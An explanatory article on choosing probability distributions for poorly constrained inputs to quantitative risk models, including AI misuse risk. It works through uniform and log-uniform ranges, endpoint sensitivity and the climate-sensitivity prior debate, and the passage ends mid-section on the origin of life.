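# Choosing input distributions for poorly constrained risk parameters

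## What an input distribution is and what to settle before choosing one

A quantitative risk model is a formula that turns estimates of several quantities into an estimate of harm. The analyst rarely knows those quantities exactly, so the model represents each uncertain one with an input distribution, a probability distribution that describes how likely its different possible values are. The practice developed in nuclear and aerospace engineering, and analysts now also use it for pollution, computer security and, more recently, the risks of AI. Plentiful measurements can determine most of a distribution's form, but for many inputs the evidence establishes little more than a rough range, and the analyst has to choose the rest.

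AI risk models contain many such inputs. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define those methods, and the field has no consensus on them, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### A small model of yearly loss

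One proposal comes from the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk from a type of deliberate attack into four factors:

yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, ten successes and $20 million in losses a year.

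All four figures are guesses. If each could be three times too high or three times too low, the true loss could be anywhere from about $250,000 to $1.6 billion. Those extremes require all four guesses to err in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they are much more likely to partly cancel out, which a distribution can show and a range alone can't. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each factor, and fit a distribution to the answers.

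### Describing a distribution

A density is a curve whose area between two values is the chance that the quantity falls between them. The cumulative distribution, written F(x), is the chance that the quantity is no larger than x, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The 0.95 quantile, or 95th percentile, is the value at which F(x) = 0.95, so 95% of the probability lies below it. The median is the 0.5 quantile. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The tails are the two ends of the distribution, where values are extreme and probabilities small. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a range from 10 to 1,000 groups spans two of them.

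The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote much of the practical advice on this subject in the late 1990s, when its staff began to receive probabilistic assessments of exposure to pollutants. Its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends plotting the density and the cumulative distribution one above the other on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both. The density shows the shape and the most likely values clearly, while the median and other percentiles are easier to read from the cumulative curve.

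Monte Carlo simulation estimates the distribution of yearly loss from the input distributions. A computer draws a random value for each of the four factors from that factor's distribution, multiplies the values, stores the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The average of the stored results estimates the mean yearly loss, and the value that 95% of them fall below estimates the 95th percentile. More draws reduce the sampling error, and EPA advises analysts to check that the mean and the tails have stopped changing as the number of draws grows. More draws don't correct a badly chosen input distribution. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the method's drawbacks.

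### Questions that come before the shape

"Harm per success" could mean the cost of one particular attack or the average cost of all successful attacks. Averages over many attacks vary much less than the costs of single attacks. If the costs of single attacks have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of $6 million, the average over 100 independent attacks has a standard deviation of $0.6 million, which is $6 million divided by the square root of 100. A model that draws one single-attack cost and multiplies it by ten successes makes all ten attacks in that simulated year equally expensive, which exaggerates the spread of the yearly total.

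In EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions For Probabilistic Assessments* (1999), experts used corn oil to make the same distinction. The oil blends many ears of corn, so its contamination is roughly an average, and one badly contaminated ear hardly matters. But the upper tail of contamination among ears matters a good deal for people who eat individual ears.

The analyst also has to decide whether the distribution describes epistemic uncertainty or variability. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity that has one true value, such as the average success rate of a type of attack last year. Variability, also called aleatory uncertainty, is real difference between cases or occasions, such as differences between targets' defences. Further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it usually cannot remove variability, only describe it more accurately.

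The same numbers give different results depending on whether they represent epistemic uncertainty or variability. Suppose the chance of success for the 200 attempts above is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. If this is epistemic uncertainty, one of the two rates applies to every attempt, and there will be either about two successes or about 18 in the year. If it is variability, half the targets have a 1% rate and half have a 9% rate, attempts fall on them at random, and the total stays near ten. The expected number of successes is ten in both cases, but the chance of more than 15 is about 36% under epistemic uncertainty and about 4% under variability.

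Murray and colleagues state that the experts' intervals in SaferAI's method express epistemic uncertainty. The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine attack scenarios and expresses risk as expected annual damage. The 95th percentile of such an output is therefore a level that the *expected* damage has a 5% chance of exceeding. Readers can easily mistake it for the loss in the worst year out of twenty, which would also depend on how much actual losses vary from year to year.

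An input can carry both kinds of uncertainty. H. Christopher Frey, who chaired the EPA workshop, described the variability in nine measurements of a pollutant by fitting a lognormal distribution (a right-skewed distribution of positive values whose logarithms follow a normal bell curve). To show the uncertainty about that curve, he drew 2,000 artificial sets of nine points from it and plotted the results as bands, which were wide in the tails. Fitting a normal distribution instead gave less uncertainty in the upper tail, but it also gave probability to negative concentrations, which are impossible. The estimated uncertainty therefore depended on the assumed shape.

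The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty affects whether a range alone justifies any distribution. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) reports asking a mailing list of risk analysts what A × B is, given only that A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B lies between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 respondents answered with a range, 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, and most of those gave A and B uniform distributions. These distributions make the product more likely to lie near the middle of its range than near either end, although nothing in the problem supports that.

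In a second example, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B is lognormal with a median of 5 and a modest spread. With a uniform distribution for A, the product of A and B falls below 1 about 15% of the time. If A is in fact always 0.2, this happens half the time, because the product is below 1 whenever B is below its median. Ferson accepts that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, but objects to reading it as a statement of how often different values will occur, since the range contains no information about frequencies. An analyst can still use a distribution to represent epistemic uncertainty, provided they interpret the output the same way.

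Limits need similar care. Hard limits follow from logic or physics, such as a chance of success lying between 0 and 1 or a count of attempts not being negative. Soft limits are judgements, such as "surely no more than 500 groups". A hard limit can rule out a distribution shape. EPA's principles give the example of an absorption coefficient, which must lie between 0 and 1, so a lognormal distribution is unsuitable because it has no upper limit. If the analyst treats a soft limit as hard, every value beyond it gets zero probability and the simulation will never draw one, even if such values are possible.

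The lack of a natural ceiling affects experts' estimates. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one attack scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the estimates varied far more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the amount of harm than for probabilities.

Analysts often truncate a distribution, cutting it off at a chosen limit, to exclude implausible values. For example, they may truncate a distribution of body weight to avoid simulating 1,500-pound people. But truncation also changes the mean, and needing it may indicate that the distribution's shape was poorly chosen. Most participants in the EPA workshop saw truncation as a last resort, though some defended it where there is a strong scientific or engineering reason for the limit.

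How much any of this matters depends on which output the decision uses. Here are two possible distributions for harm per success:

| Harm per success | Probability, narrow version | Probability, wide version |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 0% | 25% |
| $0.5 million | 25% | 0% |
| $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| $1.5 million | 25% | 0% |
| $10 million | 0% | 20% |
| $100 million | 0% | 5% |

Both versions have a median of $1 million. The mean is $1 million in the narrow version and about $7.5 million in the wide one, and two thirds of the wide version's mean comes from an outcome with a 5% chance. With ten successes a year, the expected annual loss is $10 million in the narrow version and about $75 million in the wide one. Someone who asks only whether a typical attack costs about $1 million can use either version. For someone who asks whether harm exceeds a threshold, the choice matters for some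 thresholds and not others. Both versions give a 75% chance that harm exceeds $800,000, but the chance that it exceeds $2 million is zero in the narrow version and 25% in the wide one.

EPA's experience with pollutants was similar. Its principles note that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes, though the input shapes can strongly affect the output's shape. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the agency's guidance for assessing contaminated sites, mentions a case where using a beta distribution (which stays between two limits) instead of a lognormal for an ingestion rate changes the 95th percentile of risk.

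### Justifying a choice when data are thin

EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) sets eight conditions for assessments submitted to the agency, although the policy is not legally binding. The fifth is that analysts provide tables and graphs for every input and output, explain and justify the distributions they selected, and separate variability from uncertainty where possible. Other conditions require them to report sensitivity analyses, the numerical stability of the tails, and, if possible, a conventional point estimate for comparison.

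Analysts must also discuss and account for dependencies between inputs because, as Ferson's paper shows, a good distribution for each input is not enough. If two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 are independent, their product has a 6.5% chance of exceeding 14. If their dependence is unknown, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%.

The best justification for a distribution, under EPA's principles, is a mechanism that would produce it. A quantity that results from multiplying many random factors suggests a lognormal distribution, and the waiting time between events that occur at a constant rate suggests an exponential one. Without a mechanism, the analyst can still consider the quantity's limits and the direction of any skew. When data on an important input are limited, EPA advises choosing the widest family of distributions consistent with what is known, then testing whether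 the conclusions change with the distribution's shape. For screening, the analyst may use a crude shape such as a uniform or log-uniform distribution (equal probability for equal ratios), though EPA warns that this is controversial in the absence of data. If a distribution rests on expert judgement, the analyst should say so, because readers may otherwise assume it is based on measurements.

The 1998 workshop discussed the policy's fifth condition. Its 21 participants gave their own views, which EPA did not adopt as guidance. They agreed that an analyst should define the problem before judging the data, by specifying the population, place, period and decision involved. Several preferred to ask whether data were "adequate" or "useful and informative" rather than representative, since almost no data set is fully representative.

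Whether data are adequate depends on the statistic being estimated. For example, the available data on how much soil children swallow might support an estimate of the mean but not a full distribution or a good high-end value. Similarly, a data set can be adequate for estimating a 90th percentile but not a 99th.

Often the only data come from a surrogate population, a group other than the one at risk. If the two groups are known to have different habits, the participants thought the analyst could reject the data, use them and state the uncertainty, or adjust them if there is enough information to do so reasonably. They agreed that extrapolation always adds uncertainty, and recommended trying a range of plausible adjustments to see whether the decision changes. They also recommended that analysts aim for accuracy and leave any deliberate caution to the decision maker.

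The experts disagreed about whether anything can be known about values beyond the largest observation. One said nothing can, while another thought richer data from similar situations could guide a judgement. One participant described a failure of expert opinion in which facility operators estimating contaminant releases missed spikes that later turned up in 20 to 30% of the distribution. Participants suggested running separate scenarios and reporting each result when an analyst cannot reasonably assign a distribution to an input.

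In one example at the workshop, fitting distributions of several shapes to soil-ingestion data changed the resulting cleanup goals by a factor of about two to three, enough to affect costs. Ed Garvey, an observer, questioned whether differences of that size deserved the effort when estimates of the pollution source or of toxicity could be uncertain by orders of magnitude.

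## Choosing between uniform and log-uniform ranges

An analyst who has only a lowest and a highest value for an input usually chooses between a uniform and a log-uniform distribution. A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 8 and 9. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. The choice hardly matters for a range that spans a factor of two, but over several orders of magnitude it can change a model's output a hundredfold.

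### Formulas

A uniform distribution between a and b has a constant density of 1/(b − a). In a log-uniform distribution between the same endpoints, the natural logarithm of the quantity, ln x, is uniform between ln a and ln b, and the quantity itself has density 1/(x ln(b/a)). This density falls as x rises because every doubling within the range has the same probability, but doublings at higher values span wider intervals. The interval from 4 to 8, for example, is four times as wide as the interval from 1 to 2.

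The probability that the quantity lies below x is (x − a)/(b − a) for the uniform distribution and ln(x/a)/ln(b/a) for the log-uniform. Setting each expression to one half gives the medians. The mean is the integral of x times the density. The log-uniform density is 1/(x ln(b/a)), so x times the density is the constant 1/ln(b/a), and integrating it from a to b gives a mean of (b − a)/ln(b/a).

| | Uniform | Log-uniform |
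|---|---|---|
| Density at x | 1/(b − a) | 1/(x ln(b/a)) |
| Mean | (a + b)/2 | (b − a)/ln(b/a) |
| Median | (a + b)/2 | √(ab) |
| Chance of exceeding t | (b − t)/(b − a) | ln(b/t)/ln(b/a) |

The log-uniform density peaks at the lower endpoint (*Log Uniform Law*, software documentation from CEA, the French atomic energy commission). A histogram of the logarithms is flat, but on an ordinary axis the density looks like a spike with a long tail, so a reader could easily think the analyst had favoured low values.

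### A probability between 0.00001 and 0.1

Suppose an analyst knows only that an attack's chance of success lies between 0.00001 and 0.1, a range of four orders of magnitude. With a uniform distribution, the mean and median are both 0.05, and the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding 0.01. With a log-uniform distribution, the mean is 0.0109, the median is 0.001, and the chance of exceeding 0.01 is 25%.

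For a parameter between 0.00001 and 0.1, a log-uniform distribution gives each of the four orders of magnitude a probability of 25%. A uniform distribution gives 90% to values between 0.01 and 0.1, 9% to the next order of magnitude down, 0.9% to the next and 0.09% to the lowest. An analyst who chooses the uniform distribution to stay neutral is in effect claiming to be 99% sure that the value is above 0.001.

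The log-uniform mean also depends heavily on the top of the range. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute 90% of the mean, and the true value has only about a 24% chance of exceeding it.

The difference between uniform and log-uniform distributions grows when a model multiplies inputs. For three independent factors, each with this range, the mean of the product is the product of the means, which is about 125 in a million with uniform distributions and 1.3 in a million with log-uniform ones, a 98-fold difference. The medians are further apart, at about 69 in a million and one in a billion. The product has a 97% chance of exceeding one in a million with uniform distributions and a 7% chance with log-uniform ones.

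For a wide range from a to b, the uniform mean is roughly ½ ln(b/a) times the log-uniform mean. The exact ratio of the means is 1.04 when b/a is 2, 1.4 when it is 10, 2.3 when it is 100, and 4.6 when it is 10,000, as it is here.

### The principle of indifference

The traditional argument for the uniform distribution is the principle of indifference, under which alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to expect one rather than another. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, takes this wording from the economist John Maynard Keynes. For example, someone with no reason to favour any face of a die gives each a probability of one sixth. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, trace the habit of using a uniform distribution between a known minimum and maximum to the mathematician Laplace, who argued that any other distribution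 would express information the analyst doesn't have.

A die has an obvious list of alternatives, but an analyst can divide up a continuous range in many ways. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. A cube with a half-foot side has a face area of 1/4 square foot and a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so the chance is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are. The problem gives no reason to prefer length, area or volume.

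The same thing happens with rates. Suppose a type of accident happens somewhere between once a century and 100 times a year. A uniform distribution on the yearly rate, from 0.01 to 100, implies a 99% chance that the average gap between accidents is under a year, but a uniform distribution on the average gap, from 0.01 to 100 years, implies a 99% chance that it is over a year. Vose Software's *Uninformed priors* uses this pair of quantities to show that a distribution can look uninformative for a rate and be very informative about its reciprocal.

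The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometric version in the 1880s. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we fix one end of the chord and treat all directions as equally likely, 1/2 if we fix the direction and treat all distances from the centre as equally likely, and 1/4 if we treat all positions of the chord's midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed.

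A uniform distribution on a probability p is not uniform on its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). According to lecture notes from Duke University, R. A. Fisher and other early 20th-century statisticians saw this as a major objection to Bayesian inference, which starts from a distribution for the unknown and updates it with data. The field almost died out before Harold Jeffreys revived it.

Physics also shows that indifference alone cannot determine which alternatives to treat as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of counting how particles can occupy states, each treating a different set of alternatives as equally likely. One fits photons, another fits electrons and the third fits no known particle.

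To choose between a uniform and a log-uniform range, an analyst needs a reason to treat either equal differences or equal ratios as equally likely. Defenders of the principle of indifference argue that assigning unequal probabilities implies knowledge the analyst lacks. This is a fair reason not to favour one part of a scale over another, but it doesn't determine which scale to use.

### The argument from scale invariance

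If the logarithm of a quantity is uniform, so is the logarithm of its reciprocal, its square or any fixed multiple, because these operations only flip, stretch or shift the logarithm. A log-uniform distribution therefore avoids the contradictions above. If the factory's cubes have sides between 0.1 and 1 foot, the chance of a side below half a foot is about 70% whether the analyst works with length, area or volume. In the accident example, the chance that the average gap is under a year is 50% either way.

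Jeffreys proposed a density proportional to 1/x for an unknown positive quantity x because the density keeps its form when the analyst switches from x to a power of x. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) derived the same density from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

Suppose two observers want to estimate how often an event happens. Their clocks run at different speeds, so when the first observer records a rate of λ, the second records qλ, where q is a constant. Let f be the first observer's density for the rate and g the second's.

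1. Both densities describe the same physical rate, so matching intervals must have equal probability. An interval of width dλ for the first observer has width q dλ for the second, which gives f(λ) = q g(qλ).
2. Neither observer knows anything about the time scale of the process. Their information is the same, so f and g must be the same function, and f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q.
3. Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. The density is proportional to 1/λ.

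A rate between 1 and 2 must be as likely as one between 10 and 20, because an observer who measured time in units ten times as long would record rates of 1 and 2 as 10 and 20.

A uniform distribution with known endpoints stays uniform when the units change, so a change of units alone is no reason to reject it. Vose Software gives the example of a uniform distribution from 0 to 10 kilograms, which becomes one from 0 to 10,000 grams. Jaynes's argument applies to someone who doesn't know where on the scale the quantity lies, and so has no endpoints to convert.

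The 1/λ density can't be a real probability distribution over all positive values, because it gives equal weight to every order of magnitude and there are infinitely many of them. Complete ignorance of scale is also an idealisation, as Jaynes acknowledges, since changing the scale from an atom to a galaxy would alter any practical problem. He holds that the reasoning still works within the range where the analyst really is ignorant. Cutting the density off at a and b produces the log-uniform distribution. His argument supports this shape between the endpoints but doesn't determine where to put them, which can matter just as much.

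Jaynes later applied similar reasoning to Bertrand's chords. He argued that the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position, because the question doesn't specify them, and derived a probability of 1/2. Shackel objects that the derivation pairs chords of different circles that lie along the same straight line. That suits straws thrown onto a floor, but Bertrand's question doesn't specify how to pick the chord. Likewise, an analyst who uses scale invariance to justify a log-uniform distribution needs a reason to think the rescaled problem is the same problem.

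### When scale invariance fails

The log-uniform (1/x) density holds for scale parameters, which set the size of something without any known reference size. Being positive is not enough to make a quantity a scale parameter. Jaynes gives the example of an unknown θ that could be any real number and about whose location nothing is known, so a uniform density is appropriate. If a positive quantity α is defined by θ = α − 1/α, consistency requires a density for α proportional to 1 + 1/α², not 1/α.

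Log-uniform distributions don't suit calendar dates. The ratio of the year 2060 to the year 2030 has no meaning, since it depends on where the calendar starts. The number of years from now does have meaningful ratios, but a log-uniform distribution starting at year 1 makes the event as likely to occur between years 1 and 2 as between years 10 and 20. Counts can also be unsuitable because they have a natural unit. The smallest nonzero number of criminal groups is one, so dividing every count by ten would create a different problem.

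Probabilities have no units and are bounded by 0 and 1, so Jaynes derived a different density for them. He imagined a population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about an event's probability θ. New evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the population as a whole is completely ignorant, this should leave the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. The only density that meets this condition is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is equivalent to a uniform distribution on the log-odds.

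When θ is small, 1 − θ is close to 1, so this density is almost the same as 1/θ. Between 0.00001 and 0.1 it gives a mean of 0.0113 and a median of 0.00105, very close to the log-uniform results. The two densities differ when θ is near 1. Suppose a backup system works between 50% and 99.999% of the time. A log-uniform distribution on its probability of working gives only a 0.14% chance that it is more than 99.9% reliable. A log-uniform distribution on its probability of failure, from 0.00001 to 0.5, raises that chance to 43%. For a highly reliable system, orders of magnitude are usually more meaningful for the probability of failure, so the analyst should put the distribution on that probability or on the log-odds.

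Jaynes also argued that a uniform distribution on a probability θ suits someone who knows little more than that both outcomes are possible. If you start from the density 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and observe one success and one failure, you get the uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

### Choosing in practice

How the unknown parameter arises is often the best guide to which scale to use. If it is the product of several uncertain factors, like the yearly loss in the previous section, errors in the factors act as ratios, so a logarithmic scale makes sense. If it is the sum of contributions of similar size, such as the hours needed for each step of a task, errors act as differences, so a linear scale is more natural. A product or sum of many parts tends to cluster around the middle of its scale, so a flat distribution is a rough choice even on the right scale.

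If the range comes from an expert, the analyst should find out whether the expert thinks in ratios. Vose Software's *Modeling opinion of a variable that covers several orders of magnitude* describes an expert who thinks a gram of meat could contain anywhere from 1 to 10,000 bacteria, and is just as likely to contain about 100 as about 1,000. A uniform distribution over that range has 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles near 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500, while the expert would probably say 10, 100 and 1,000. Sampling an exponent uniformly from 0 to 4 and raising 10 to that power matches the expert's view. Vose Software recommends checking a few percentiles with the expert, and drawing the cumulative curve directly if they are far off. For the attack probability above, the analyst could ask whether the value is as likely to be above 0.001 as below it. An expert who instead puts the median near 0.05 has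 a uniform distribution in mind.

The analyst also has to consider whether the quantity could be zero. *Uniform Distribution*, in the documentation for the simulation program GoldSim, specifies that a log-uniform distribution needs positive endpoints. A tiny lower endpoint is a poor substitute for zero because it adds orders of magnitude to the range, each of which gets an equal share of the probability. It's better to give zero its own probability. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the attack can't work, and the log-uniform range applies otherwise, the mean falls from 0.0109 to 0.0087 and the chance of exceeding 0.01 falls from 25% to 20%.

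An expert may have a most likely value as well as a range. A log-triangular distribution rises in a straight line to a peak and falls again on the logarithmic scale. Vose Software suggests a smoother curve of the same kind, the PERT distribution, for an expert who thinks 500 bacteria is most likely. An analyst who can't decide between the two scales can use a mixture, in which each simulated draw comes from the uniform distribution with some probability and otherwise from the log-uniform. Applied to the attack probability, these options give:

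| Distribution from 0.00001 to 0.1 | Mean | Median | Chance above 0.01 | Mean product of three, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.050 | 0.050 | 90% | 125 |
| Half uniform, half log-uniform | 0.030 | 0.018 | 58% | 28 |
| Log-uniform | 0.011 | 0.001 | 25% | 1.3 |
| Log-triangular, peak at 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 12.5% | 0.1 |

The log-triangular distribution puts less probability at both ends of the range than the log-uniform does. Because the top end contributes most of the mean, the mean falls by more than half, so the log-triangular is not a midpoint between uniform and log-uniform.

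The mixture's results depend on its weights and on how the analyst applies them. The table assumes a separate random choice of scale for each of the three factors. If one choice applies to all three, the mean product is 63 per million instead of 28. Not knowing which scale is right doesn't justify equal weights. Shackel considers averaging over every possible way of assigning the probabilities and finds that Bertrand's problem returns, because there are many ways to treat those assignments as equally likely. The analyst therefore has to defend the weights as a judgement about which scale fits the quantity.

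Infinitely many distributions fit between a minimum and a maximum, so Ferson and colleagues propose calculating with bounds that enclose them all rather than choosing one. For the three factors, this shows only that the product lies between 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.001. They acknowledge that the method gives no specific answer, but expect even analysts who want one to find it useful for checking results.

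## Setting the endpoints of a range

Moving an endpoint of a uniform or log-uniform distribution changes a model's results even if the shape stays the same. The size of the change depends on which of the two distributions is used and on which endpoint moves.

### What each endpoint controls

The mean of a wide log-uniform range from a to b is close to b/ln(b/a), so it depends directly on the top of the range but only on the logarithm of the bottom. For the attack probability, which ranges from 0.00001 to 0.1, halving the top cuts the mean by 46%. To get a similar cut by changing the bottom, the analyst would have to lower it 10,000-fold, to one in a billion.

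The two endpoints together determine how much probability each order of magnitude gets. Extending the range at either end lowers the probability of every order of magnitude already in it.

| Log-uniform range | Probability per order of magnitude | Mean | Median | Chance above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.1 | 25% | 0.0109 | 0.001 | 25% |
| 0.0000001 to 0.1 | 17% | 0.0072 | 0.0001 | 17% |
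| 0.00001 to 1 | 20% | 0.087 | 0.0032 | 40% |

Raising the top of the range tenfold multiplies the mean by eight, while lowering the bottom a hundredfold reduces it by only a third. If three independent factors share the original range, the mean of their product is 1.3 in a million. Lowering the bottom for all three reduces that mean to 0.4 in a million, and raising the top instead increases it to about 650 in a million.

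With a uniform distribution, the bottom of a wide range has almost no effect on the mean. If the top is 0.1, the mean is about 0.05 whether the range starts at 0.00001 or 0.0000001. Raising the top to 1 raises the mean to about 0.5.

### Why no range is wide enough to be neutral

Making a log-uniform range extremely wide because the endpoints are uncertain is itself a strong assumption. If the top stays at 0.1, the chance of exceeding 0.01 is 10% for a range of ten orders of magnitude and 1% for a range of a hundred. If the quantity has no ceiling and the bottom stays fixed, the chance of exceeding any given value approaches 100% as the analyst raises the top.

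A log-uniform distribution needs chosen endpoints because the 1/x density has an infinite total over all positive values. Statisticians call such a density improper.

Improper densities can still be useful in Bayesian inference. The analyst multiplies a prior (the distribution before seeing the data) by the likelihood (the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown), then scales the result to a total of 1 to get the posterior. If the data make very low and very high values sufficiently implausible, the posterior is a proper distribution even when the prior isn't.

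Suppose an analyst uses the prior 1/λ for the yearly rate λ of some accident and has ten years of records. If the records show one accident, the posterior mean is about 0.1 a year, whether the prior's lower endpoint is 0.0001 or 0.000001. If they show none, the data can't distinguish a low rate from an extremely low one. The posterior mean is 0.016 with a lower endpoint of 0.0001 and 0.009 with one of 0.000001, and it keeps falling as the endpoint approaches zero. Endpoints therefore matter most for events that have never happened, which are often the events a risk model is meant to assess.

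### Absolute limits and percentiles

A range such as "between 0.00001 and 0.1" can mean that values outside it are impossible or only unlikely. Experts often mean the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leave a 10% chance that the value is outside the range.

If 0.00001 and 0.1 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-uniform distribution, the four orders of magnitude between them hold 90% of the probability. The full range must then span 4/0.9, or about 4.4, orders of magnitude, from 0.000006 to 0.167. The mean is 0.0163, so an analyst who treats the percentiles as absolute limits and uses a mean of 0.0109 understates the mean by a third. For the product of three such factors, the mean is 4.3 in a million, but the analyst would calculate 1.3 in a million. A uniform distribution with the same percentiles would have a lower endpoint of about −0.006, which is impossible for a probability.

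The error grows with the number of inputs in a model. If ten independent inputs each have a 90% chance of lying between their stated percentiles, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. A simulation that cuts off every input at those percentiles therefore has a 65% chance of excluding the true combination of values. In SaferAI's method, experts are asked to state a confidence level along with each range, which helps to avoid this mistake.

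### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued at length about an upper endpoint for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A 1979 report put the sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In the early 2000s, researchers began to estimate it from observations using Bayesian methods, and many chose a uniform prior to represent ignorance.

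Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that the choice of prior could strongly affect the results. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the climate feedback, a measure of how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms, so a prior that is uniform in sensitivity favours high sensitivities much more than one that is uniform in the feedback. They proposed making the prior uniform in the quantity a study is trying to estimate, and used a range of 0 to 20°C for sensitivity.

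Annan and Hargreaves objected in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* that this range implies a 70% chance, before any data, that sensitivity exceeds 6°C. Even a range of 0 to 10°C, used by another group, implies a 40% chance. They also showed that the observations could not correct for the choice of range. Satellite measurements gave a roughly normal distribution for the feedback, with a small probability near zero. Very high sensitivities all correspond to a feedback near zero, so as sensitivity increases, the likelihood levels off at a small positive value instead of falling to zero. Under a uniform prior, each extra degree at the top of the range therefore adds about the same amount of probability, so the total is infinite without a cut-off.

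The effect is large. Suppose the measured feedback is 2.3 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and sensitivity is 3.7 divided by the feedback. The same data then give these results:

| Uniform prior on sensitivity | Chance above 6°C before the data | Chance above 6°C after the data | 95th percentile after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10°C | 40% | 7% | 7°C |
| 0 to 20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
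| 0 to 50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |

Annan and Hargreaves also argued that the proposed rule is inconsistent. If a measurement of X gives 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a uniform prior on X implies a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3. A uniform prior on X⁴ implies a 7.8% chance of the same event (X⁴ above 81). Someone who accepted both figures would pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a bet that returns 1 if X⁴ is above 81. They would spend 1.04 in total and always get back 1.

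As an alternative, they based the prior on what scientists believed before seeing the data. A prior from a survey of experts, updated with the satellite measurements, gave a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.6°C. They then tried a prior with much heavier tails, proportional to 1/((S − 2.5)² + 3) between 0 and 20°C, where S is the sensitivity. This prior gives a 15% chance that S is above 6°C and a 5% chance that it is above 10°C, yet the updated range was only 1.3 to 4.2°C. The same prior still allows high results. If the measured feedback had been 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the range would have been 6.4 to 14.3°C. The cut-off has little effect because the prior's tail falls steadily. With the feedback figures used in the table, extending the cut-off from 20 to 50°C raises the 95th percentile by only about 0.01°C.

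The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), compared several published estimates on one graph by giving them all a uniform prior that stopped at 10°C. It noted that this changed the medians and 95th percentiles of estimates that had used a wider range. Across the studies it reviewed, the 95th percentiles ranged from 5°C to 10°C or more, depending partly on the prior.

Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, reported that Frame and colleagues had miscalculated their likelihoods. In a correction that year, they raised their 95th percentile under a uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C but maintained that their main conclusion about the importance of priors still stood. Lewis favoured a prior calculated from how informative the data are at each value. He found that using a uniform prior instead raised the median by almost 50% and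 nearly tripled the 95th percentile. For the satellite study, the IPCC had listed a 95th percentile of 14.2°C under a uniform prior. Lewis compared this with about 3.5°C on the study's original basis, which was nearly uniform in the feedback.

Part of the disagreement was about which question to answer. Frame and colleagues wanted to report what someone with no earlier knowledge could learn from one study. The blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) replies that users want the best estimate from all the evidence. An analyst building a risk model to inform a decision usually needs that best estimate too, and so has a reason to reject a prior that nobody believes.

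More evidence eventually made the choice less important. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined studies of physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they varied their assumptions. Ancient climates provided the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C.

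### The origin of life

The lower endpoint is the harder one to set when estimating how readily life arises. Life appeared on Earth within several hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, but this may be only weak evidence that life arises easily, because intelligent observers may take billions of years to evolve. If they do, they could only find themselves on a planet where life started early, even if such planets are rare.

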